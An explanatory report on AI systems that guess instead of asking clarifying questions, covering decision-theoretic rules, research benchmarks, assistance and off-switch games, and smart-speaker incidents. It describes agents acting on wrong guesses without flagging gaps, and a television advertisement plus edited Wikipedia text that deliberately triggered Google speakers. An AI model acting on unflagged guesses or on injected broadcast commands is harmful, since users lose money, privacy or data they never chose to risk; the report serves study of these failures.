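# Failure to ask clarifying questions as a cause of harm by helpful AI systems

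## What it means for an AI system to fail to ask

A failure to ask occurs when an AI system receives an unclear or incomplete request, guesses what the user wants, and answers or acts on that guess although a question would have settled the matter. The result can be an answer to the wrong question, an unwanted delivery or a lost file. People have reported such harms from voice assistants, chatbots and shopping agents. The concern is older than these systems in their current form. In 1999 Eric Horvitz listed "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the problems of the computer "agents" of the day. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) repeats the phrase and tests how far AI assistants support people's control over their own affairs, including whether they ask when a query leaves out something crucial.

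### Models, agents and tool calls

Most chatbots are built on language models, which are programs that predict what text comes next from the text so far. Developers train a language model on enormous collections of writing until it predicts well, then train it further to follow instructions. The model can produce a fluent continuation of almost any request, including an incomplete one, and nothing about prediction forces it to stop when information is missing.

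An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by buying things, sending messages or changing files. It works in a loop in which the model chooses a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as new text, and the model chooses again. To use a tool, the model makes a tool call by writing out the tool's name and the values the tool needs, such as a payee and an amount for a payment tool, and the software executes the call.

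Older systems for booking flights or setting alarms used a "frame", which *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes as a list of slots that the system must fill, such as origin, destination and departure date. Each slot has its own question, and the simplest systems keep asking until every slot is filled. The software can therefore detect a missing date as an empty slot. When a language model writes a tool call, a missing date can go undetected, because the model can put a plausible date in the date field and the booking software then receives a call that looks complete.

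Preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes late in a model's development. People, or other models in their place, judge which of two responses to the same request is better, and the developers train the model towards the kind of response the judges prefer. When one response is a question to the user and the other is a full answer, the choice depends on the judges and on how much they know about what the user had in mind.

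### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable meanings that call for different answers or actions. For example, someone with two Annas in their address book might say "text Anna that I'm running late". They could mean either one, and if the message goes to the wrong Anna, the person waiting for them won't know about the delay.

An underspecified request has a clear meaning but leaves out information the system needs to carry it out correctly. For example, "Book me a train to Leeds" is easy to understand, but the system can't book the right ticket without knowing the day.

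Researchers use "underspecified" and "ambiguous" in different ways. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long tasks, distinguishes them much as this report does. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "underspecification" for both and divides it into ambiguity and missingness. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies a word with several possible referents as one type of underspecification. A figure for "underspecified" requests in one study may therefore include requests that another study would call ambiguous. Some requests could also fit either category. Pu and colleagues give "List top customers" as an example of a missing criterion, but it could also be called ambiguous, since "top" might refer to revenue or to number of orders. The classification matters little in such cases, because the same clarifying question resolves the request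 either way.

Speakers routinely omit details that a listener can infer from context, which keeps conversation short (*Let Me Clarify*, 2026). This causes problems when the listener cannot infer them. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches for sources over many steps and then writes a long report. When a researcher rewrote a question after seeing an answer, the study compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 such pairs, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Because the sample covers only three people and questions they chose to rewrite,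 it cannot show what share of all requests has a gap, but it gives an idea of what people discover they should have mentioned.

Some gaps in a task's instructions are harmless and need no clarifying question. Pu and colleagues deleted information from office tasks and ran agents several times on each shortened version. In a batch of 233 versions, the agents failed every time in 146, got varying results in 54, and reliably worked out the missing information in 15. These proportions reflect the choice of what to delete, because the procedure favoured information that looked both critical and hard to guess.

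### Four ways to check with a person

A *clarifying question* is a question to the user, before the system answers or acts, about what the user meant or what is missing. Huang and colleagues apply a useful restriction when they count such questions: the request must go explicitly to a person. An agent that rereads a file or checks a tool's output has been careful, but it has not asked. (Their count also takes in requests for permission, which belong under the next heading.)

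A *confirmation request* asks for a yes or no to a specific action that the system is about to take.

In a *read-back*, the receiver repeats an instruction as understood so that the sender can correct it. The term comes from radio communication. ANAC's *readback*, an entry in the Brazilian civil aviation agency's glossary, gives the international definition, in which the receiving station repeats a message, or the appropriate part of it, so that the sender can confirm it was received correctly. Hospitals also use read-backs. In an example from AHRQ's *Tool*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a physician orders amoxicillin by telephone, 875 mg every 12 hours for 7 days. The nurse writes the order down and reads it back, and the physician answers "Correct". The full cycle of instruction, read-back and the sender's check is called *closed-loop communication*.

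*Handing the decision over* means that the system stops and leaves the choice, or the act itself, to a person. AHRQ defines a handoff between clinicians as a transfer of information together with authority and responsibility. The transfer of authority and responsibility distinguishes a handoff from a question. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work alongside people, makes the same distinction. It treats asking which account to use as clarification, but asking the person to log in or sign as a matter of control, because the person then performs the step.

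One request can call for any of the four. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the plumber.

| Way of checking | What the user sees | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "There are two unpaid invoices from him, £180 and £240. Which one?" | A gap or a second meaning that the system has detected |
| Confirmation request | "Pay £240 to J. Marsh now? Yes or no." | The kind of action, here a payment |
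| Read-back | "Paying the plumber's March invoice, £240, from the joint account." | Receipt of the instruction, whether or not there is any doubt |
| Handing over | "The bank needs your signature. The form is ready for you to finish." | A step beyond the system's ability or authority |

The forms overlap in practice. One of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a flight-booking system that repeats the itinerary and adds "Is that correct?", combines a read-back with a yes-or-no question. The right-hand column matters most because only the clarifying question depends on the system detecting that something is unclear.

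*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a proposed protocol for contact between agents and people, includes a simulated repair that involves two of these triggers. An agent has to fix a web service and finds two configuration files that might be the live one. Its confidence in either falls below a set threshold, so it asks the engineer to choose. Later, it needs approval to restart the service however confident it is, because the protocol marks a restart as a critical action.

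### When a failure to ask has caused a harm

When an AI system guesses and harm follows, its failure to ask counts as a cause only if a question would have prevented the harm. This requires three things. First, the user or someone else the system could reach had the missing fact. Second, the system had a sign that the fact was missing, or could have had one. Third, someone would have heard the question and answered it before the harm occurred.

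Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday to order a cake for Saturday's party. The agent picks a walnut cake without asking about allergies, and a guest with a nut allergy falls ill. The failure to ask is a cause of the illness if the user knew about the allergy, the agent had a sign that allergies mattered, such as a box for them on the bakery's order form, and the user could have replied by phone before Saturday. If the guest had never reacted to nuts before, nobody could have told the agent about the allergy. Even when the failure to ask is a cause, it isn't the only one, since the user could have mentioned the allergy and the bakery could have labelled the cake. Whether asking would have been worth the interruption is a separate question.

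Wen and colleagues argue that agents should distinguish uncertainty that further searching can resolve from information that only the user can give. An agent planning a museum visit can look up the opening hours, but no search will reveal whether the user would rather go alone. If the missing fact was in a calendar that the agent could open, asking would still have worked, so the case counts as a failure to ask, but a developer who wants to prevent a repeat should fix the search first. Sometimes the user doesn't know the fact either. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming agents, examines whether users can answer the questions agents ask. A shopkeeper who complains that the website is slow seldom knows which database query is to blame, though a colleague or a technician might. Liang and colleagues propose a registry of people's expertise that agents could use to find someone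 who can answer.

Most arguments about particular cases will be about whether there was a sign that the system needed to ask. Some signs are plain, as when two contacts match a name or a tool call fails because a required value is missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a design in which a failed call of this kind prompts a question to the user. Other requests give no sign at all. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users between 18 and 34 that loses its age limit and becomes a request for all users. The altered request is still a valid task, and no one reading it could tell that a limit was missing. Vague wording falls between these extremes. Pu and colleagues found that phrases like "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions in their trials, and suggest that a complete omission may be easier to recognise.

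A sign counts as one the system "could have had" if it was in the request, the earlier conversation or the available tools, even if the model missed it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the readings an input permits from those a particular model can recognise. If only the readings a model recognises counted, the weakest models would never fail to ask, which is absurd. The standard should not rely on hindsight either, because everybody sees the second meaning after an accident. The fair test is whether a competent person with the same words and tools would have hesitated beforehand.

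A system can also notice a gap and go ahead anyway. Wen and colleagues sorted the behaviour of three research agents into asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and proceeding without indicating that anything was missing. The last category, labelled "unaware", was the most common for every agent. The classifier worked from the agents' written reasoning and answers, so an agent labelled "unaware" may have noticed the gap without mentioning it. An agent that states its assumption at least leaves a record that it noticed.

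Whether a question would have prevented harm depends partly on whether an answer would have come in time. People take minutes or hours to reply, while an agent can take its next step within milliseconds. To handle this mismatch, Liang and colleagues have the agent save its state, send the question and suspend work until the reply arrives. If only the agent's own action can cause the harm, pausing prevents it for as long as the agent waits, and what matters is whether anybody would ever have replied. If delay causes the harm, as when a visa application is due at midnight, a reply the next morning is too late. The question also has to be specific enough to get the missing information; "Any preferences for the cake?" might never have brought up the allergy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models merely instructed to clarify either asked about every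 query or asked vague questions that failed to recover the missing information.

### When the system is sure of something false

Some errors look like failures to ask but are not. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a system that receives the instruction "Make an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104" and extracts Chris, Gates 104 and 11:30 a.m. It fills every slot but gets the time wrong. The instruction was complete and unambiguous, so the system had no gap to ask about, provided it also had no competing value or low confidence score that could have prompted a question.

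Jurafsky and Martin describe a common scheme in which a system's confidence determines whether it checks what it heard. The system rejects the input at low confidence, confirms explicitly at the next level, confirms in passing at the one above, and does not confirm at all when confidence is very high. This saves time when the scores are accurate, but when a score is high and wrong, the system skips a check it needed. If the system instead always reads back what it heard, as in "Chris at 11:30 in Gates 104", the user has a chance to object however confident the system was.

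A read-back gives the user only a chance to catch an error. The aviation rule in ANAC's entry requires the controller to listen to the read-back and correct any discrepancy at once, and a user who is half listening may do neither. A read-back also exposes only the errors that it repeats. Suppose a user asks an agent to empty the duplicates folder, and the agent has wrongly classed the only copy of a contract as a duplicate and moved it there. If the agent reads back "Emptying the duplicates folder," the user will agree, because it matches the instruction word for word. A confirmation request that listed the files might have saved the contract.

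Users can find it hard to tell this kind of error from a failure to ask. Li and colleagues report that models given underspecified queries often commit to a single interpretation and produce confidently wrong answers, so the user sees the same confidence as in the case of the misheard appointment. The error is a failure to ask if the request, the conversation or the tools contained a sign of the gap, because a better model could then have asked. Without such a sign, only a check made whether or not the model had doubts could have caught the mistake.

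## When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question takes time and effort to answer and delays the task, even when it prevents a mistake. A system that asked about every gap would prevent a few serious losses but constantly annoy its users. Decision theory offers a way to weigh the burden of asking against the harm of a mistake, and its simplest form needs only three numbers.

### The basic rule

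Let p be the chance that the system's best guess about a request is right, L the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. A system that acts at once goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks and the answer settles the matter, the user pays c and the loss never happens. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a user tells an agent "cancel my Friday booking", and the calendar shows two bookings for that day, a restaurant table and a hotel room. Based on earlier messages, the agent estimates a 0.8 probability that the user means the table. The restaurant keeps deposits and has a waiting list, so cancelling the table by mistake would be a loss of 50 for the user. Having to answer a question would be a loss of 1. Cancelling the table without asking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, ten times the loss from asking,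 so the agent should ask.

Now suppose the restaurant will reinstate a cancelled table within the hour for a fee of 2. The agent is as unsure as before, but the expected loss drops to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than 1. The agent should cancel the table and promptly tell the user, so that they have time to reverse a mistake.

Under the same rule, the system should ask whenever p is below 1 − c/L. It needs to be more than 98% sure to act without asking when the loss is 50, but only more than 50% sure when the loss is 2, so no single confidence threshold suits both cases.

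The rule applies when the answer removes all doubt. If the answer only raises the chance of acting correctly from p to r, the question is worth (r − p) × L. Asking "Which booking, the table or the hotel?" brings r close to 1. Asking "Any preferences about Friday?" might raise the chance from 0.8 to 0.81, which is a gain of 0.5 when L = 50, too little to justify asking.

Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, meaning how much the expected outcome improves if one learns a fact before deciding. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on language models. Their agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and finds the action with the best expected result. It then simulates the possible answers to a candidate question, works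 out the best action after each, and averages the results. It asks the question if this average exceeds the expected result of acting now by enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

Dong and colleagues tested this method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. In a test that mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for an agent that asked questions until its confidence passed a tuned threshold. Dong and colleagues set the stakes in advance, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, whereas a deployed agent would have to estimate L as well as p.

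### Doing part of the task

An agent can often do something between asking and acting. Suppose the restaurant lets customers suspend a booking for a day without giving up the table. The agent suspends it and sends a one-line note. Reading the note counts as a loss of 0.3 for the user, and correcting a wrong guess, which is needed one time in five, adds a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, against 1 for asking and 10 for an irreversible cancellation. Suspending does better than asking because the user has to respond only when the guess was wrong, and better than cancelling because a suspended booking can't lead to a loss of 50.

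*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) recommends that software unsure of a user's goal should prefer "doing less" and getting it right. Its example is LookOut, which read the email a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and helped schedule any meeting mentioned there. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

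LookOut also had a version of the ask-or-act rule, with the third option of doing nothing, because nobody had requested its help. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz then gave each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. His paper explains the method with graphs, and the numbers below are only an illustration.

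| | User wants the calendar | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With these utilities, doing nothing is best below a probability of about 22%, asking is best from there to about 86%, and opening the calendar is best above that. An unwanted window does more harm to a user deep in other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more from inaction, so the program can act when it is less sure. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. Horvitz reports data on how long several users read a message before they wanted help, but no trial of whether the thresholds led to good choices.

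### How people decide

People make this trade-off in conversation without calculating it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how speaker and listener establish that the listener has understood, a process they call grounding. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", and answers "no" only after he says "yeah". Speaker and listener aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and the criterion rises when details matter. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

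Speakers often leave out more than a listener can infer. Clark and Brennan explain that speakers and listeners try to minimise their joint effort, and that it often takes less effort to say something rough and let the listener query it than to plan a perfect sentence. An incomplete request is therefore sensible when the listener will ask if necessary. If an assistant never asks, its users are relying on a partner that doesn't do its share of the work.

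The time and effort needed to ask a question depend on the medium. Asking takes a second face to face, but by email it can take hours, and the other person has to recall what the message was about. Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of this kind, including those of delay, mistakes and repairs. They don't measure these costs, so their theory predicts whether a medium makes people more or less likely to ask, but not the point at which they decide a question isn't worth asking.

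*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people tend to act as the rule predicts. In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies for characters such as a bartender whom a customer asks "What drinks do you have?" When the customer was equally likely to want a cocktail or a soft drink, participants chose a clarifying question more often if the drinks list was long. If it was short, they tended to choose a reply naming every drink, since a complete answer serves either customer and takes little effort.

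In the second experiment, about 120 people imagined that someone had told them to do something, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask or to act. A mistake might mean opening the wrong kitchen cabinet or, when the stakes were higher, breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Some doubt about what the speaker meant raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, and more doubt did not raise it further. Higher stakes added only 4 or 5 points. Both effects are in the direction the rule predicts, but stakes mattered much less than doubt. The consequences were imaginary, which may have muted the effect of stakes.

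### Choosing which question to ask

Even when asking is worthwhile, most possible questions would not help. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) gives the example of someone who posts a vague request for help with the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good reply. Asking the make of the person's wifi card is irrelevant, and asking whether they have one exact version will probably get an unhelpful "no".

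Rao and Daumé score a question by its expected value of perfect information. For each possible answer, they multiply its probability by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, then sum the products. They trained neural networks to estimate both quantities on 77,097 posts from the StackExchange help forums, each paired with a reader's question and the poster's answer. For a new post, the system ranked the questions people had asked about the ten most similar posts.

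Ten experts then judged the candidate questions for 500 posts, two experts to a post. The system's ranking agreed with their judgments better than the simpler methods did. The experts rarely agreed on the single best question (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Agreement rose to 0.87 when one expert's best question only had to be acceptable to the other, so a post usually has several good questions. The data can't be used to train a system to recognize when not to ask, because every post in the collection had drawn a question.

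*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids the need for expert judges by setting each task as an optimisation problem, so that a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision. A fact that can't change the decision isn't worth asking about, however uncertain it is. Some training methods instead score questions by information gain, which measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. A question about whether the restaurant table is by the window can then score well, even though the answer doesn't affect which booking to cancel.

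### Assistance games

The ask-or-act rule treats the user as a source of answers, whereas an assistance game treats the user and the machine as two players with the same goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program either behaviour.

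In one example, a human wants some mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. If every degree of preference is equally likely, making 90 of either item brings an average reward of 45, while the mixed batch brings 50 whatever the human prefers. A robot that can't ask should therefore make the mixed batch. If it could learn the exact preference first, its average reward would be about 68, so the knowledge is worth about 18. Without the mixed option, it would be worth 22.5. Having a safe middle option makes a question less valuable, though here a question that took little time or effort would still be worth asking.

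*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), from the same group, gives the robot a choice between carrying out an action, proposing it and waiting, and switching itself off. If the human lets good actions through and stops bad ones, proposing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Suppose cancelling the right booking is worth 20 to the user. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6 on average. Proposing the cancellation first is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, because the user blocks the bad cases. The difference is 10, the same figure as in the ask-or-act rule. The game leaves out the human's time, so the robot never has a reason not to propose. It would have one if the game included c, or if the human judged badly.

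Exact solutions to assistance games are usually too slow to compute while a system is running. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds them only for problems where a single step resolves the robot's uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use an approximation. A language model writes several guesses at what the user wants and weights them. The system then simulates how the user would answer a question or correct an action, and asks only if it expects a better result from asking than from not asking.

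On a household planning task, this system satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions on that task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The system also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, users could easily correct a wrong answer, and the system often concluded that asking first was no better than answering and being corrected. Language models played the users in these experiments. A real person may not notice a wrong answer, in which case answering first loses its advantage.

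### Why a model's doubt is hard to use as p

The rule needs a value for p, and a language model doesn't supply a reliable one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to a text are often sensitive to typos and length, which have little to do with the text's meaning. A common alternative is to ask the model the same question many times and use the share of responses that give the most frequent answer as its confidence.

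Repeated sampling can't distinguish doubt about the facts from doubt about what the user meant. *What Is a Clarification?* uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. Suppose a model knows both actors and, over 100 samples, answers "Johansson" 80 times and "Holloway" 20 times. If the user instead specifies the 1967 film, a model with a shaky memory might answer "Holloway" 80 times and a wrong name 20 times. Sampling puts p at 0.8 in both cases. Asking helps in the first case because the user can say which film they meant. In the second, the user doesn't know the actor's name, so r equals p and asking gains nothing. The model should then look the answer up or say that it is unsure.

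Sampling can also hide an ambiguity. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film will answer "Johansson" every time and appear certain. *What Is a Clarification?* therefore measures ambiguity relative to a given model, by the number of valid answers that model can produce. Its method, CircleClar, has the model list every plausible answer several times. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question to which only that answer is correct. It then answers the specific question repeatedly, and CircleClar keeps the original answer if the model reliably returns to it. The model should abstain if no answer survives, give the answer if one does, and ask for clarification if several do.

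The evaluation tested four models on 1,000 ambiguous factual questions, a cleaner set of 100, and 96 ambiguous database requests. CircleClar recovered the set of answers best in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the cleaner set with GPT-5.4-mini, it scored 74 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and spurious answers, while collecting the answers from 50 samples scored 56. With the stronger GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 69 and sampling scored 62, but a rival method that generates clarified versions of the question scored 78.

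CircleClar still doesn't provide p, because it counts possible answers without estimating how likely the user is to mean each one. A reading that one user in a thousand intends counts as much as the obvious one. A false answer that the model gives consistently also passes the check. If the model has information about only one film, it should answer without asking under this scheme, and a user who meant the other film will get the wrong name.

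### When the user doesn't know either

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who tells a programming agent to make it retry failed payments. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so a simple retry will charge customers twice. The owner hasn't realised this, so they couldn't have mentioned it if asked. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should treat such an instruction as evidence of what the user wants to achieve, and work out the rest from the project.

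In one study of 100 real sessions between users and programming agents, 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have found 52% in the project itself. For the rest, the user was presumably the more likely source, although some users may not have known the requirement at the start either.

To test whether agents can find such requirements, Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening instruction never covered more than two, but the agent could discover the rest by reading files and running experiments. It could also question a user, played by a language model, who knew only part of what was needed.

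The eight strongest models' first-attempt completion rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate fell from 64% to 11%. On the first attempt, models that Liu and colleagues told to treat the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 points more of the requirements than models told to follow it literally. Up to three rounds of complaints from the simulated user helped, but models still did worse than with a complete instruction. An audit of 100 failed attempts attributed 72 to mishandled evidence. In 21 of them, the agent ran a test that showed the fault but never fixed it.

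In these tasks, the agent could find every missing requirement itself, so the results can't show how often a question would have helped in ordinary work. When the answer is in the project, it is better for the agent to look for it than to ask, because reading a log takes none of the user's attention.

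## Voice assistants that acted on misheard, overheard or children's commands

A voice assistant has to work out from sound whether anyone gave an instruction, what the words were and who said them, and it can get any of these wrong. Several well-known cases of AI systems acting on a wrong guess involve smart speakers, although in at least one the device apparently did ask before acting.

### From sound to action

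In a letter to two US senators, Amazon (2018) described how its Echo speakers, which run the Alexa assistant, handle a command. The speaker listens for a wake word, such as "Alexa", in a short recording that it continually overwrites. When it detects the word, it lights up and streams audio to Amazon's servers, including the fraction of a second before the word. The servers check for the wake word again with more powerful software and cut the stream if they can't confirm it. Otherwise, they turn the audio into text and work out what the user wants.

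*Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes that last stage in more detail. The software generates several interpretations of a request, each combining an intent, such as playing a video, with details, such as the title. It gives each interpretation a confidence score and normally acts on the one with the highest score. In one example, the words "harry potter" score 0.9 as a request to play a video, 0.8 as a request to read a book and 0.6 as a request for a soundtrack.

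The assistant could check with a person at any step. The examples in the middle four rows of this table come from Kim and colleagues, who worked on Alexa at Amazon.

| Step | What can go wrong | A question that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Wake word | "A lesson" sounds like "Alexa" | "Were you talking to me?" |
| Transcription | "Thirteen" sounds like "thirty" | "Do you mean thirteen or thirty?" |
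| Intent | The user says "turn on off" | "Do you mean turn on or turn off?" |
| Details | The recording ends at "turn on the" | "Sorry, turn on what?" |
| Choice of service | The user says "get me a ride" | "Do you want Uber or Lyft?" |
| Action | The assistant is about to message the wrong person | "Send this to Sam, yes or no?" |

Amazon's letter mentions questions at two of these points. Alexa asks for the length of a timer if the user leaves it out, and it asks for confirmation before an "important action" such as sending a message. Otherwise, users generally discover a mistake from Alexa's reply. Someone who asked for 30 minutes and hears Alexa start a 13-minute timer can correct it.

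Kim and colleagues estimated that only about 23% of the utterances Alexa's software flagged as ambiguous needed a clarifying question, because in the rest the software's top guess satisfied the user. The share was about 60% for utterances that seemed cut off and 17% for those with two similar transcriptions. They trained a model to predict when a question was necessary. It scored about 67 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both needless and missed questions, compared with about 37 for always asking.

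A program labeled the data for this experiment by judging user satisfaction from each exchange and the user's next words. It counted a wrong timer the same as a wrong purchase, so the 23% does not account for the stakes of each error. None of the study's five kinds of ambiguity concerned who was speaking or whether they were speaking to the device.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television shows to seven smart speakers running assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. They repeated the test to cover the material twice in the US and twice in the UK, 536 hours in total, and filmed the lights that show when a speaker is listening. The highest rate of false activation was 0.95 per hour. On some devices, one false activation in ten lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture part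 of a private conversation. Most false activations did not recur reliably when the team replayed the same audio, so users would struggle to learn which words to avoid.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, tested 11 smart speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof room. They played 13 samples of English audio, each 24 hours long, drawn from television shows, news and recordings made for speech research. Over these 312 hours, the wake word "Alexa" was falsely triggered 99 times, about once every three hours. Microsoft's Cortana had 197 false triggers, Google's speaker 16 and Apple's 8. False triggers included "commuter" for "Computer", "OK, cool" for "OK Google" and "a city" for "Hey Siri".

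Results for Apple's speaker differ sharply between the two studies. In the US part of the first study, it had 51 different false activations in 134 hours of audio. Different counting rules may explain some of the gap. Dubois and colleagues counted every activation without the exact wake phrase, so "Siri" without "Hey" was an error, while Schönherr and colleagues excluded words related to the wake word.

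Neither study measured how often a false activation led to a wrong action. In Schönherr and colleagues' tests, a second check on the servers rejected about half of the false activations overall and all but 8 of Cortana's 197. Both teams tested the devices of 2019 and 2020 with hours of continuous speech, and a household may be quieter.

Schönherr and colleagues also found that the software of a first-generation Echo scored each possible wake word from 0 to 1 and activated above 0.57, or above 0.43 when the speaker was playing music or on a call. The wake word doesn't indicate whether a request for a joke or a purchase will follow, so a check that takes account of the stakes has to come after the assistant has worked out the request.

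### The Portland recording

Alexa had such a check in May 2018, when an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple's conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. The employee phoned to warn them. The husband didn't believe it until the employee mentioned that the couple had been talking about hardwood floors. The wife, identified only as Danielle, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that she felt "invaded" and would never plug the device in again.

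According to the statement Amazon gave KIRO 7, the Echo made four mistakes in a row. It woke up when it heard a word that sounded like "Alexa", then interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?" and matched something in the conversation to a name in the contact list. It then asked whether that name was right and interpreted more of the conversation as the answer "right".

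Danielle said the device gave no audible warning. Both accounts could be true, since the family had Amazon devices in every room and might not have heard a question from one of them.

By Amazon's account, the Echo did ask before sending the message. The first part of the causal test holds, because the couple knew that they weren't sending a message. The third part fails, because no one heard the question and answered it. The check relied on the same microphone and speech recognition that had already misheard the conversation three times, so the Echo could also mishear the conversation as a "yes". Asking the husband to confirm with a tap on his phone would have avoided this weakness, provided that the Echo treated silence as a refusal.

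In its letter to the senators, Amazon called such events "exceedingly rare" and mentioned fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mistaking a conversation for a request to send a message. The senators had asked for the number of complaints about misinterpreted commands of any kind, which the letter did not include. Complaints are also an incomplete measure, since the sender may learn of the message only if the recipient gets in touch. Amazon said customers spoke to Alexa billions of times a month, so a sequence of errors with odds of one in a billion would still happen about once a month.

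### The dollhouse orders

In January 2017, a family in Texas received a $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies that the parents had not ordered. According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017), their Amazon account showed that their six-year-old daughter had asked Alexa, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" Most reports treated her question as the order.

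The fact-checking site Snopes found reasons to doubt this story. In a video of the account's log, Alexa responded to the sentence by saying it couldn't find the answer. In February 2017, Snopes repeated the sentence and variations of it to two Alexa devices, and neither device started an order. When its testers did use the word "order", Alexa showed the item and price, asked for a spoken yes, and handled two items as separate orders. Amazon told Snopes that every voice purchase needed that yes. The tests can't rule out that an earlier version of the software behaved differently, but they suggest that the child also said something else. IBTimes UK's *TV news anchor accidentally gets viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order dollhouses* reported that the child denied buying anything but admitted asking for cookies and a dollhouse.

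If Amazon's description is right, Alexa did ask for confirmation, but a child probably answered. The failure was to ask the wrong person, since the parents knew that nobody with authority to spend their money had placed an order. A child's voice was a sign that something might be wrong, but Stephen Cobb, a researcher at the security company ESET, explained that the devices couldn't tell a child from a parent (Fox 13, 2017). A message to a parent's phone before the parcel left would probably have prevented the delivery. The harm was fairly easy to reverse, since Amazon accepted free returns on physical goods, whereas no one can take back a recording once someone else has heard it.

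The story then spread through television. On a San Diego station, the presenter Jim Patton said he loved the little girl "saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'", and viewers complained that their own Echos had responded by trying to order dollhouses. In later retellings, hundreds of unwanted dollhouses arrived, but Snopes found no viewer who had received one. Some Echos may well have activated and asked whether to buy a dollhouse, but they would not have completed the purchase without a yes. If so, the confirmation request prevented the unwanted purchases the story is known for, and viewers were only interrupted.

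### The Burger King advertisement

Three months later, Burger King set off speakers on purpose. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes an actor telling viewers that 15 seconds is too short to explain the Whopper, then saying, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Nearby Google Home speakers answered from the burger's Wikipedia page. In its Cannes Lions award entry (2017), the advertising agency said the ad triggered thousands of devices but did not explain how it counted them.

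Pranksters edited the Wikipedia page to list cyanide and toenails among the ingredients, according to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*. Google soon stopped its Home speakers from responding to Burger King's advertisement.

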